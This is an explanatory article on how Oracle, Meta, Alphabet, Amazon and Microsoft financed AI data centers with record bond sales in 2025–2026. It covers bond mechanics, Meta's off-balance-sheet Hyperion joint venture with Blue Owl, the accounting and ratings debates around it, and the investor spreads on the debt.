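# The 2025 hyperscaler bond wave and the debt financing of AI data centers

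## Why the cloud companies began to borrow, and what they sold

Between September 24 and November 17, 2025, Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon sold $80.5 billion of dollar bonds. All four were building data centers for artificial intelligence so quickly that the work had begun to strain even their finances. They and Microsoft are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers and either rent out the computers or use them for their own products.

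Until then these companies had typically funded such spending with cash, as Reuters noted in *Tech companies tap debt markets to fund AI and cloud expansion*. They had sold bonds before, but never on this scale. In October a separate company that owns Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana borrowed a further $27.3 billion, which does not appear as debt on Meta's balance sheet.

### How a corporate bond works

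A corporate bond is a loan that a company takes from many lenders at once, in pieces that the lenders can resell. The company pays interest at a fixed rate (the coupon), usually twice a year, and returns the amount it borrowed (the principal) on a set date (the maturity). According to Meta's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025), an investor paid $9,988.80 for $10,000 of the longest bond that Meta sold on October 30. Meta pays that investor $575 a year until November 2065 and then returns the $10,000. The investor earns 5.757% a year on the purchase price, which is the bond's yield.

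A long-dated US Treasury bond yielded 4.657% at the time. The gap of 1.1 percentage points, or 110 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), is called the spread. Investors treat the US government as about the safest borrower, so the spread is roughly what they charge for the extra risk of lending to Meta.

Three agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, grade that risk. A rating of BBB- or higher (Baa3 on Moody's scale) is investment grade, and many insurers and pension funds buy only bonds that meet this standard. A company whose rating falls below it loses many of its potential lenders.

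These bonds give the lender no claim on a data center. Amazon's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2025) describes its bonds as unsecured obligations of the parent company, ranking equally with its other senior unsecured debt. If the AI data centers earn little, Amazon still owes the interest and can pay it out of retail, advertising or ordinary cloud services, so the lender is judging the whole company.

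A bond sale can be over in a day. The banks running it announce an opening spread, called price talk, and take orders. If orders far exceed the bonds on offer, the banks lower the spread, some investors drop out, and the banks divide the bonds among the rest. On September 24 the banks opened Oracle's 40-year bond at about 165 basis points, according to Treasury & Risk's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025). Orders for all of Oracle's bonds that day peaked at nearly $88 billion, and the banks lowered the 40-year bond's spread to 137 basis points. Oracle raised $2 billion with that bond, so the 28-basis-point reduction saves it $5.6 million a year in interest.

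### Where the cash went

Capital expenditure is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers. Free cash flow is the cash left from its operations after capital expenditure. The company can return this cash to shareholders, spend it on acquisitions or use it to pay down debt.

Meta is a good example because its annual results, published in January (Meta, 2026), include both its spending and the other claims on its cash. The figures are in billions of dollars.

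| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 91.3 | 115.8 |
| Capital expenditure | 39.2 | 72.2 |
| **Free cash flow** | **52.1** | **43.6** |
| Share buybacks | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| Taxes on employees' share awards | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| Dividends | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Stakes in private companies | 0.0 | 18.3 |
| Acquisitions | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| **Cash from new long-term debt** | **10.4** | **29.9** |

The share-award line is a cash cost because, when employees receive shares as pay, Meta keeps back some of the shares and pays the employees' income tax in cash.

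In 2024 Meta's free cash flow covered all five uses listed below it, with nearly $3 billion left over. In 2025 cash from operations rose by 27% while capital expenditure rose by 84%, so free cash flow fell. Meta also spent $18.3 billion on stakes in private companies, up from almost nothing in 2024. The five uses totaled $72.5 billion, about $29 billion more than free cash flow, and the bond sale brought in $29.9 billion.

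In 2025 Meta's cash from operations was 1.6 times its capital expenditure, so its business earned enough to pay for its data centers. Meta was short of cash only because it also wanted to buy back its own shares and take stakes in other companies while building at that rate. Without the buybacks, it would hardly have needed the bonds. In that sense the borrowing paid for buybacks as much as for servers, though spending on servers and the buildings that house them had grown the most.

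Meta was also borrowing ahead of need. Its quarterly results, released on October 29, showed $44.5 billion in cash and marketable securities, down from $77.8 billion at the start of the year, and long-term debt flat at $28.8 billion (Meta, 2025). In the same release, Meta warned that capital expenditure would grow by a "notably larger" dollar amount in 2026. It sold the bonds the next day and bought back no shares in the final quarter. At year-end it held $81.6 billion in cash and securities against $58.7 billion of long-term debt. In effect, it still had most of the money it had raised, and it planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in the coming year. The low end of that range is about equal to the cash its operations generated in 2025.

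The other companies were spending on a similar or larger scale. Alphabet expected capital expenditure of $91 billion to $93 billion for 2025, according to Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet Sells $25 Billion in Corporate Bonds* (2025). That was more than its third-quarter sales of $87.5 billion. Amazon's capital expenditure came to $131 billion, according to a CNBC figure cited in AskFuzz's *Amazon plans $25B US bond sale for AI infrastructure* (2026). Oracle's cash flow turned negative in 2025 for the first time since 1992. Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers to spend about $3 trillion on data centers and other infrastructure by the end of 2028, and thought their cash flows could fund about half.

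Debt was also cheap, because Treasury yields had been falling and spreads were narrow by historical standards. Companies of all kinds took advantage, selling more than $190 billion of investment-grade bonds in the US between the start of September and the day of Oracle's sale. Interest on Meta's $30 billion of bonds comes to about $1.54 billion a year, under 2% of its operating income for 2025. A company in that position can borrow at little cost and keep its cash for other uses.

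### The four sales

The amounts and maturities below come from Oracle's *Final Pricing Term Sheet* (2025), Meta's equivalent document, Amazon's *Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) and *Alphabet in $17.5 Billion Offering and €6.5 Billion Offering* (2025), an announcement by Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb. Ratings are in the order Moody's, S&P, Fitch.

| Company | Date (2025) | Amount | Maturities | Ratings | Stated use of the money |
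|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | September 24 | $18 billion in six parts | 2030 to 2065 | Baa2 / BBB / BBB | Capital expenditure, investments or acquisitions, debt repayment, other general purposes |
| Meta | October 30 | $30 billion in six parts | 2030 to 2065 | Aa3 / AA- | AI and data-center spending; general liquidity |
| Alphabet | November 3 | $17.5 billion in eight parts, plus €6.5 billion in six | 2028 to 2075 (euros: 2028 to 2064) | Aa2 / AA+ | General corporate purposes, possibly including debt repayment |
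| Amazon | November 17 | $15 billion in six parts | 2028 to 2065 | A1 / AA / AA- | General corporate purposes, possibly including debt repayment, acquisitions, capital expenditure and buybacks |

Oracle's bond sale was the second-largest US investment-grade sale of the year at the time, behind the $26 billion that the food company Mars had raised in March. Five weeks later, Meta passed both with a $30 billion sale. It was the largest since the drug maker Pfizer raised $31 billion in 2023, according to PitchBook's *Meta completes $30B bond deal amid AI investment surge*, and tied for fifth-largest ever in the investment-grade market. Pfizer had borrowed to pay for an acquisition, while Meta had no takeover of that size to fund.

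Alphabet and Amazon had sold bonds less often. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the November offering was only the fifth time Alphabet had raised money in the capital markets since it became Google's holding company in October 2015. Alphabet had also sold $5 billion of dollar bonds that April and €6.75 billion in its first euro sale, the firm reported in *Alphabet in $5 Billion and Inaugural €6.75 Billion Offering* (2025). Amazon had not sold a dollar bond since 2022, TechInformed reported.

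Much of the debt is long-term, with about $37 billion of the $80.5 billion due in 2045 or later and only $16 billion due by the end of 2030. Alphabet's longest bond runs for 50 years. The companies will have replaced the servers they bought in 2025 many times over before these long-term bonds fall due, so the risk to lenders is acceptable only if the rest of the business lasts. For the companies, the long terms mean that a few bad years in AI would not, by themselves, force them to repay much of the debt at once.

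The bonds' stated purposes commit the companies to very little. Amazon could spend the money on almost anything, including buying its own shares. The DESK's *Origination* reported that Meta told investors it would use the money as longer-term funding for its AI and data-center spending, while PitchBook gives the purpose as general liquidity. Both accounts can be true, because borrowing for general purposes frees Meta's operating cash for servers, and nobody outside the company could tell which money bought what. The evidence that these bonds were for AI comes mostly from the companies' spending figures and plans, and hardly at all from the bonds' terms.

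### Why Oracle was different, and Microsoft absent

Oracle came to the market in a weaker position than the other three. S&P rated it BBB, five steps below Meta and two steps from losing investment grade. Both S&P and Moody's had a negative outlook on it, meaning that a downgrade was more likely than usual. Oracle had about $95 billion of long-term debt at the end of August, before the sale. Meta had less than a third of that and far more cash coming in.

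Oracle could hardly have fulfilled its contracts without borrowing, whereas Meta borrowed so that it could do several things at once. After years of trailing Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud computing, Oracle had won very large contracts, above all from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and from Meta. A cloud company has to rent, equip and power data centers before its customers' payments arrive, and forecasters expected this to cost Oracle hundreds of billions of dollars over the following years. Analysts expected its cash flow to get much worse and not to turn positive again until 2029. CreditSights, a research firm, estimated that Oracle would need to issue around $65 billion of debt through 2028.

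Robert Schiffman, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, saw those contracts as the reason to lend. He argued that Oracle already had tenants for its data centers: "They've already come, contracts are in place, the demand is there." That is a fair answer to the worry about empty data centers, but lenders to Oracle were still relying on OpenAI to be able to pay for the full length of its contract. Oracle had also announced that week that it would replace its longtime chief executive, Safra Catz, and Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies wondered whether the company would stay as disciplined about costs without her.

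Some of the money that Meta raised from bondholders may also go to Oracle as revenue and help Oracle pay its own bondholders. Meta is an Oracle customer, and it told investors in October that it would meet part of its need for computing power by contracting with outside cloud providers.

Microsoft sold no bonds in these weeks, although Reuters counts it among the companies that were together spending $400 billion on data centers, nearly double the previous year's figure. Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, so the cost of borrowing was not an obstacle. The most likely explanation is that its cash from operations still covered both construction and payments to shareholders. The journalist Jim Edwards wrote in *Big 5 AI 'hyperscalers' have quadrupled their use of debt* (2025) that all five companies generated more than enough cash to cover their operations, but Oracle's cash was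 already too little to cover construction as well.

### How much they borrowed in 2025

Totals for the bond sales vary with the deals they include. The four autumn sales in dollars add up to $80.5 billion. Alphabet's November euro bonds, worth about $7.5 billion, bring the total to $88 billion. Reuters reported "almost $100 billion" from recent bond offerings without a breakdown. Adding Alphabet's April sales would bring the total to just over $100 billion, so the Reuters figure is plausible for a slightly different selection of the same deals.

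The largest total, $121 billion, comes from Yuri Seliger, a Bank of America analyst whom Edwards quotes. Seliger's note is dated November 17, so the total leaves out the last six weeks of the year. It includes $27 billion for Hyperion, which leaves $94 billion for the companies' own bonds. It is unclear whether that includes Amazon's sale, made the same day as the note. The autumn sales and Alphabet's April sale come to $85.5 billion in dollar bonds, including Amazon's. Replacing Amazon's bonds with Alphabet's euro bonds gives almost exactly the same sum. Either way, about $8 billion of the $94 billion remains, and Oracle's January sale, which neither sum includes, could account for it.

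The number became famous because it was compared with the previous five years, when the five companies together issued an average of $28 billion a year. Seliger's total is more than four times that average, or more than three times without Hyperion.

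## How Meta financed Hyperion off its balance sheet

The $27 billion that Seliger counted for Hyperion is for a data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta will be the only tenant. Meta has promised to cover much of the loss if it leaves and the campus has fallen in value.

### Who put in what

Meta (2025) announced the financing on October 21 as a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specializes in private credit (loans that funds and insurers negotiate directly, outside banks and the public bond market). Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%, and they agreed to split the campus's cost of about $27 billion in the same proportions. That cost covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, but not the servers.

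The money moves in five steps:

1. Meta put the land and the unfinished buildings into the venture.
2. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash.
3. The venture paid Meta about $3 billion.
4. The two owners pay for the rest of the construction, 80% from Blue Owl's side and 20% from Meta.
5. From 2029 Meta rents the finished campus, and the rent goes to the lenders and the owners.

The $3 billion payment to Meta appears to have reduced its share of the venture to 20%. For Blue Owl's $7 billion to equal the other 80%, Meta's remaining stake had to be worth about $1.75 billion, so the land and buildings it contributed must have been valued at roughly $4.75 billion. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter lists the stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025, close to the $1.75 billion implied by this calculation.

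Reports of Blue Owl's investment differ. Wirz, in *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street*, put it at about $3 billion, less than half of the $7 billion in cash that Meta announced. Both figures can be right, because Blue Owl borrowed most of its contribution. The borrower was Beignet Investor LLC, a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which is a company that exists only to own one asset and borrow against it. Beignet's asset is Blue Owl's share of the venture. Probably about $3 billion of the first $7 billion was the funds' own money and the other $4 billion came from Beignet's lenders.

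Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds that pay 6.58% interest and are due in 2049. PIMCO, a large manager of bond funds, bought $18 billion of them, about two thirds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to *Meta's $27 billion bet* (Goldman, 2025), which called the sale the largest private debt offering ever. S&P, the only agency to rate the bonds, gave them an A+, one step below Meta's own rating.

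S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* describes the notes as financing Beignet's partnership with Meta, which places the debt on Blue Owl's side of the joint venture, although some accounts treat Beignet as the venture itself. The notes raised more than Blue Owl's 80% share of the $27 billion cost, which is $21.6 billion. Most of the extra money probably covers interest during construction, because interest on the notes is about $1.8 billion a year and Meta pays no rent until 2029.

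### Four-year leases and a 16-year guarantee

Each lease runs for four years, and Meta can renew it for up to 20 years in total. The initial terms commit Meta to about $12.3 billion of rent, or $3.1 billion a year. That total is less than half of what Beignet borrowed, so the lenders need Meta to keep renewing or someone else to take over the campus. If Meta renews every time, its last lease ends in 2049, when the notes fall due.

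American data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, according to Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). AI has shortened them because the chips and related equipment last only four to six years. At each renewal, Meta would have to decide whether to keep paying rent and whether to fill the buildings with new hardware.

Few investors would lend for 24 years against a four-year lease. Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee (RVG), a tenant's promise to pay the owner if the property is worth less than a set threshold when the tenant leaves. The threshold starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than Beignet's debt, and declines over time.

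To illustrate with invented figures, Meta would pay $9 billion if it left when the threshold had fallen to $24 billion and the campus was worth $15 billion. If the campus was worth $26 billion, Meta would pay nothing. Blue Owl would sell the campus, repay the noteholders first and keep the rest.

The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, which should include four of Meta's chances to leave. If Meta stays beyond the last of them, it owes rent until the notes mature. The lenders therefore rely on Meta throughout, either for rent or for the guarantee, though the guarantee pays only if "certain conditions are met." Meta's freedom to leave is less valuable than it looks, because Meta is most likely to want to leave if demand for AI computing has collapsed, when other tenants would be scarce and the campus would be worth little.

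At the end of March 2026 Meta put its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion, almost unchanged from December.

| Part of the exposure | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Meta's existing stake | 2.37 |
| Rent for the initial lease terms | 12.31 |
| Guarantee, if the campus were worth nothing | about 28 |
| Construction money that Meta still owes | about 3.3 |
| **Total** | **45.99** |

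The construction figure is Meta's total minus the other three figures. It is close to the expected amount, since Meta's fifth of the $27 billion cost is $5.4 billion and Meta had already invested over $2 billion. The total is slightly higher than the worst case, because the threshold will have fallen by the time Meta has paid four years of rent.

### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

When the leases begin in 2029, Meta will record the rent for the initial terms as a liability. Three judgments under US accounting rules keep the rest off its balance sheet.

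The first concerns renewals. A company counts the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's interprets as more than 70% certain. In 2026, Meta can fairly say that it does not know whether it will want these buildings, and the chips to fill them, in 2033.

Companies normally record a guarantee at its fair value as soon as they give it, but the accounting rules exempt a residual value guarantee that is part of a lease. Meta therefore has to record an expected payment only if it is "probable," and it would owe a payment only if it left and the campus was then worth less than the threshold. Meta says payment is not probable and has recorded nothing.

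Under these two tests, Meta can leave both the later rent and the guarantee out of its liabilities, even though it will owe one or the other unless the campus holds its value. If Meta put its chance of renewing the lease at 60%, for example, renewal would be too uncertain for it to count the rent, and leaving would be too unlikely for it to count the guarantee.

The third judgment is whether Meta must consolidate the entity, which means counting its assets and debts as Meta's own. A company must consolidate an entity of this kind if it both directs the activities that most affect the entity's economic results and stands to gain or lose significantly from those results. Meta clearly stands to lose, because it has guaranteed up to $28 billion, so the outcome depends on whether it directs those activities.

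Meta argues that the activity that matters most is remarketing the campus, meaning finding later tenants or selling the buildings, and that Meta does not control it. This has some logic, because while Meta is the tenant, the leases largely settle the venture's income, and the main uncertainty is what the campus would earn without Meta. But Meta is managing the construction, will manage the property and will occupy all of it. Remarketing begins only if Meta decides to leave, and that decision is entirely Meta's.

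Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, meaning one that required especially difficult judgment. EY wrote that checking Meta's conclusion was "especially challenging" because it had to judge which activities were most important and who directs them. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion article in a capital markets trade publication, called this "a bright red flag" and argued that another auditor might have required consolidation.

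That overstates what a critical audit matter means. Auditors use them to point out complicated areas, and nothing in the auditing standards links them with questionable accounting, deepquarry and McKenna explain in *Beyond the hype*. They also found this one unusual because it was new and concerned a specific transaction, and because only a handful of S&P 500 companies had so far received more critical audit matters than the year before. EY thought Meta's conclusion was permissible and hard to judge, which does not mean it thought the conclusion was aggressive.

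In February 2026, Moody's accepted that companies could follow accounting rules and record neither the renewals nor the guarantee, but warned that lenders could then underestimate the likely payments. It said it might increase its own measure of a company's debt based on what it expected the company to pay. Moody's analyst David Gonzales told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction."

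S&P, which Beignet had hired, took a different view in October. It acknowledged that the campus's importance to Meta would normally be a reason to count the debt as Meta's, but thought the deal gave Meta enough freedom to justify leaving it out. It also added no debt for the residual value guarantee (RVG). IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) quotes S&P's reason as "significant headroom between the RVG and a third-party appraisal value." An independent appraiser thought the campus would be worth well over the guarantee's threshold, and at that value Meta would have nothing to pay.

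That appraisal predates the campus's completion, and Meta would probably leave only if the market had become much worse. Moody's has the better approach for estimating what Meta might owe in a downturn. The disagreement matters little for Meta's rating because Meta had low debt for its size, but IFR pointed out that a similar adjustment could hurt Oracle, which had a much lower rating.

### The comparison with Enron

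Enron, an American energy company, hid debts in off-balance-sheet vehicles before it collapsed in 2001. The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* says that the hyperscalers are using the same accounting trick, but concedes that this is legal.

The comparison with Enron is mostly wrong for Hyperion, because Enron's investors did not know what it owed. Meta has published the rent, the length of the leases, the starting threshold of the guarantee, its largest possible loss and its reason for leaving the venture out of its accounts. Critics of the deal, including IFR and Moody's, took much of their evidence from Meta's filings.

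Moody's noted that the rules may let Meta go many years without publishing an updated estimate of what the guarantee will cost. Investors can find the maximum loss in a footnote but cannot easily tell whether a loss is becoming more likely. This is a good reason to want better disclosure, but it is far from concealment.

### What Meta gained and what it paid

Meta received $3 billion in cash and will get a campus without raising most of the construction money itself. If Beignet's notes had been on Meta's balance sheet, Meta's long-term debt at the end of 2025 would have been about $86 billion instead of $58.7 billion. The deal also left investors more room to buy the $30 billion bond that Meta sold the same month, since many of them limit how much they lend to one company.

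In return, Meta accepted a higher borrowing cost. Beignet's notes paid 225 basis points more than Treasuries, according to the investment-notes site invest24, while Meta's own 40-year bonds paid 110 basis points more. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $314 million a year. Wirz compared the notes' 6.58% with a 5.5% yield on a similar Meta bond, which puts the difference at about $295 million a year. Meta bears this extra cost through its rent, which has to cover the interest Beignet pays.

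The notes rose by about 10% of their face value when trading began, IFR reported, giving the buyers a paper gain of around $2.7 billion. The rise suggests that they would have accepted a lower rate, so Meta may have paid more than it needed to.

The deal also favored Blue Owl. Its funds get 80% of any increase in the campus's value, while Meta's guarantee protects them against much of any fall. Alexey Teplukhin, a managing director at Blue Owl, said the firm was aiming for "a fixed-income risk with an equity-like return."

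An extra $300 million a year is under 0.3% of the cash that Meta's operations generated in 2025, so Meta can easily afford it. But IFR fairly points out that Meta did not seem to have too much debt before the deal. Meta kept most of the risk that Hyperion would fall in value, gave up most of the possible gain and drew heavy scrutiny. The deal makes most sense if Meta expected to borrow far more in later years and wanted a second source of money before it needed one.

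### Larger commitments and later deals

Hyperion is a small part of what the hyperscalers have promised to pay. Estimates of the rest differ because they include different obligations. Moody's and Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) both counted leases that had not yet begun. Nikkei's total, reported in Yamada's *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (2026), also includes other contracts. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports Morgan Stanley's figures, and The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports Bloomberg's.

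| Count | Published (2026) | Total | Companies | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | February | $662 billion | All five hyperscalers | Leases not yet begun |
| Nikkei, in Yamada | July | $1.65 trillion | All five | Leases not yet begun, and chips and servers on order |
| Bloomberg, in The Next Web | July | About $2.4 trillion | All but Oracle | Leases, purchase commitments and other contracts |
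| Reuters | August | $1.09 trillion | All five | Leases not yet begun |
| Morgan Stanley, in Axios | August | About $2.8 trillion | All five, plus the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom | $1.1 trillion of leases not yet begun (hyperscalers only) and $1.7 trillion of purchases |

Bloomberg's count of tech companies' AI commitments had passed $3 trillion by late October, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Part of the rise since July came from adding Oracle to the count. The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

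Comparing the Moody's and Reuters totals is more useful because both counted the same kind of lease at the same companies. The total grew about 65% in roughly half a year. Meta's share rose from $183 billion in March to $279 billion in Reuters' August count, and Meta signed another $68 billion of leases in July.

These totals are not ordinary debt. Reuters warns against adding the leases to debt because the lease figures count payments spread over many years, whereas a balance sheet shows what those payments are worth today. The companies will also receive buildings and chips in return. Nikkei calls its total "hidden debt," but acknowledges that the companies disclose the commitments in the notes to their financial statements.

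Nikkei's count of Meta's hidden debt, about $420 billion, almost exactly matches the sum of the $182.9 billion of leases not yet begun and the $237.7 billion of other non-cancelable contracts in Meta's March report. Neither amount appears to include the $28 billion guarantee that made Hyperion controversial, so Nikkei's count may omit it too.

Matt Britzman, an analyst at the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, was less worried in City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount*. He thought off-balance-sheet deals looked modest beside the combined cash flows of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which he expected to approach $700 billion in 2026. That is reasonable for vehicles like Beignet but harder to accept for all the commitments together, since Nikkei's total, which also includes Oracle, is more than two years of that cash. Oracle has the most to worry about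 because its $260 billion of leases mostly run for 15 to 19 years, and it has warned that its customers' contracts may not last as long.

In July 2026, five months after Moody's criticism, Meta announced that it would use the Hyperion structure again, in a venture with BlackRock for a $14 billion campus in El Paso, Texas (Meta, 2026). BlackRock's funds take 80% and Meta 20%. Meta contributes land and unfinished buildings worth about $2.3 billion and gets about $1 billion back, a payment that it says brings the stakes into line with that split. The leases last four years, with four options to extend. The guarantee covers the first 16 years and starts at about $13 billion, again slightly above the debt of $12.5 billion.

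Sean McDevitt of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, who advised Meta on Hyperion, had called the deal "replicable," but IFR doubted that other companies could count on their auditors to accept it. The El Paso deal does not show whether they could, because Meta was again the tenant.

Other deals have used a tenant's creditworthiness in different ways. Oracle signed a 15-year lease with the developer Vantage for two data centers in Texas and Wisconsin, and more than 30 banks joined a $38 billion loan secured by the buildings. Oracle's longer commitment gives lenders much of the protection that the guarantee provides at Hyperion.

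CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, has borrowed against its customers' contracts. Its $8.5 billion loan of March 2026 reportedly relies on contracts with Meta (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *CoreWeave*). Meta has to pay under such contracts only if CoreWeave delivers the computing power, so the lenders take a risk on CoreWeave as well as on Meta.

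## How bond investors priced the debt

Buyers of the Hyperion notes demanded about twice the spread Meta paid on its own bonds. Since September 2025, buyers of the hyperscalers' ordinary bonds have also demanded higher spreads, though most still expect the companies to repay.

### Why a spread can widen without more fear of default

Funds cap how much they lend to any one borrower. Suppose a $10 billion fund allows 2% per company and already holds $180 million of Meta's bonds. It can buy only $20 million more, however safe it thinks Meta is. Meta then has to attract other buyers with a higher yield. Borrowing through a separate company like Beignet doesn't get around the cap for investors who count that company's debt as Meta's. Loren Moran of Wellington Management told Reuters that some institutions were near their limits once they added such vehicles' debt to the parent company's, according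 to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*.

Bond indexes add to the pressure because they weight companies by how much debt they have. When a company borrows more, index funds must buy more of its bonds, which helps the borrower. Active managers can refuse, and many do not want a portfolio dominated by a few AI companies. Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at Goldman Sachs, tracked nine AI companies: the five hyperscalers, Nvidia, AMD, Super Micro and Broadcom. Their share of the investment-grade index rose from under 4% to over 6% within a year, according to 鉅亨網's *高盛示警：AI債券發行空窗期即將結束！* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

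Expected bond sales also affect spreads. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. If a bond with a duration of 12 pays a spread of 80 basis points and the spread widens to 100, its price falls by 2.4%, which equals three years of the original spread. An investor who expects new bonds to widen spreads soon will therefore wait or demand the wider spread now.

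John Queen, a portfolio manager at Capital Group, doubted that wider spreads would slow the borrowing. In Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*, he asked whether a company that expects a 30% to 50% return on AI would care about another half or full percentage point of interest. If it doesn't, even bonds that look cheap now are "going to be a better deal down the road."

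### The order books of 2025

Demand was strong in autumn 2025. Alphabet drew about $90 billion of orders for $17.5 billion of dollar bonds, slightly more than Oracle's peak orders of nearly $88 billion, and its banks cut the spread on the 50-year bond from about 135 basis points to 107, according to Wealth Professional's *Alphabet raises $25B in bonds to fund AI and cloud infrastructure*. Meta had paid a spread of 110 basis points on its 40-year bond days earlier.

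Amazon's bond sale on November 17 drew roughly $80 billion of orders, but they fell by 40% after the banks lowered the spread. Quartz reported that this was about double the usual drop. Investors often order more than they want because they expect to receive only a fraction, so the peak overstates demand. Even so, about $48 billion of orders remained for $15 billion of bonds.

The new-issue concession, the extra yield compared with the borrower's existing bonds, is a better test of whether a borrower got a good price than the cut from the opening spread, which banks deliberately set high. The concession on AI-related deals has averaged about 8 basis points since early 2025, according to Goldman figures in 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. At that rate, Amazon would have paid an extra $12 million a year on its $15 billion of bonds.

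The bonds already trading lost value. Spreads for Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet widened that autumn from around 50 basis points toward 80, according to Bank of America data in Quartz. The spread for the broad investment-grade market was 78 basis points in early November, so four of its strongest borrowers had lost most of their advantage over an average one. But 78 was still very low, as spreads that year had been the narrowest in 15 years.

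### Oracle's bonds and default swaps

By mid-November 2025, one of Oracle's five-year bonds yielded 104 basis points more than Treasuries, twice its spread in mid-September. The price of five-year credit default swaps on Oracle, which pay out if the company defaults, had also more than doubled, to the highest since 2023. By spring 2026 their price had more than tripled, according to figures from the bank MUFG that Quartz cited.

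By mid-November, spreads on Oracle's bonds overall had widened by 48 basis points, compared with about 30 for the other four companies. Investors had better reasons to worry about Oracle. Its debt had passed $104 billion, and it had to borrow more to fulfill its contracts, which made its existing bonds riskier.

Oracle's position had worsened by the time it returned to the market on November 2, 2026. S&P now rated it BBB-, one step above junk, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血* (2026). Its banks initially marketed the longest new bond, due in 20 years, at about 360 basis points over Treasuries, compared with 165 for a 40-year bond in September 2025. The fixed-rate bonds paid coupons of 7% to 8.65%, and Oracle sold $10 billion of new shares alongside them, priced 11.2% below the last close, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes*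 (2026).

A few days earlier, insuring Oracle's debt had cost about 275 basis points a year, or $275,000 for every $10 million. Insuring Meta's had cost 116 basis points, according to Bloomberg figures cited in InternetUA's *Microsoft уперше за дев'ять років виходить на ринок облігацій* (2026).

### What the companies sold in 2026

The table shows bonds sold from January through October 2026, in billions of dollars. Most figures come from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* by Brill (2026), Invesco's head of North American investment-grade credit. The figure for Microsoft's sale, which Brill leaves out, comes from *Microsoft Returns to the Bond Market to Fuel Massive Capital Spending Plans* by Atkins (2026). Alphabet's foreign-currency figure comes from a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026).

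| Company | Dollar bonds | Other currencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 63 | about 36 | about 99 |
| Alphabet | 45 | 35.8 | 80.8 |
| Meta | 25 | | 25 |
| Oracle | 25 | | 25 |
| Microsoft | 25 | | 25 |
| **Total** | **183** | **about 72** | **about 255** |

Most published totals for 2026 fit this table, although they cover different periods and markets. Vanguard's total of $132 billion, cited in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI-Related Debt is Changing the Bond Market*, runs to the end of July. Atkins's total of $182 billion, up from $93.3 billion in all of 2025, adds the August and October sales but covers only the US market. Goldman's total of $296 billion covers all currencies and includes the first days of November, when Alphabet sold €6 billion of bonds, Oracle sold $10 billion and two other deals raised $25 billion.

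Alphabet then sold its first bonds in Hong Kong dollars and Singapore dollars. On November 20 it raised another C$6 billion ($4.19 billion), according to Reuters' *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026). Those sales took the five companies' total past $300 billion.

Some higher totals include other borrowers. Bloomberg's total of $313 billion, which InternetUA reported at the end of October, also includes data center developers. JPMorgan's September estimate of about $320 billion also includes Nvidia and the vehicles that own leased data centers, according to 卜 in *高盛警告：AI债务市场进入“风暴眼”，短暂喘息之后将迎来更大冲击*.

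Banks kept underestimating the borrowing. Bank of America raised its 2026 forecast from $140 billion to $175 billion in March, after Amazon alone had sold about $54 billion. Goldman expected $250 billion (Mark, 2026, *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record*), but Microsoft's October sale took the total past that. Less than a day earlier, Goldman had said that Microsoft would not need to borrow that quarter.

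Goldman thought some companies were borrowing early for 2027 because they feared that selling bonds might become harder. Early borrowing should leave less to borrow in 2027, but Goldman raised its forecast for that year from $420 billion in September to $440 billion in November.

### A split market

In September 2026 Reuters described a divided market, in which AI-related borrowers paid about 115 basis points over Treasuries, compared with 78 for the broad investment-grade market. Aon, an insurance broker, drew $65 billion of orders for a $13.5 billion sale that month, and its banks cut the spread on the 30-year bond by 35 basis points. Alphabet, by contrast, had to offer investors a large concession to complete its August sale.

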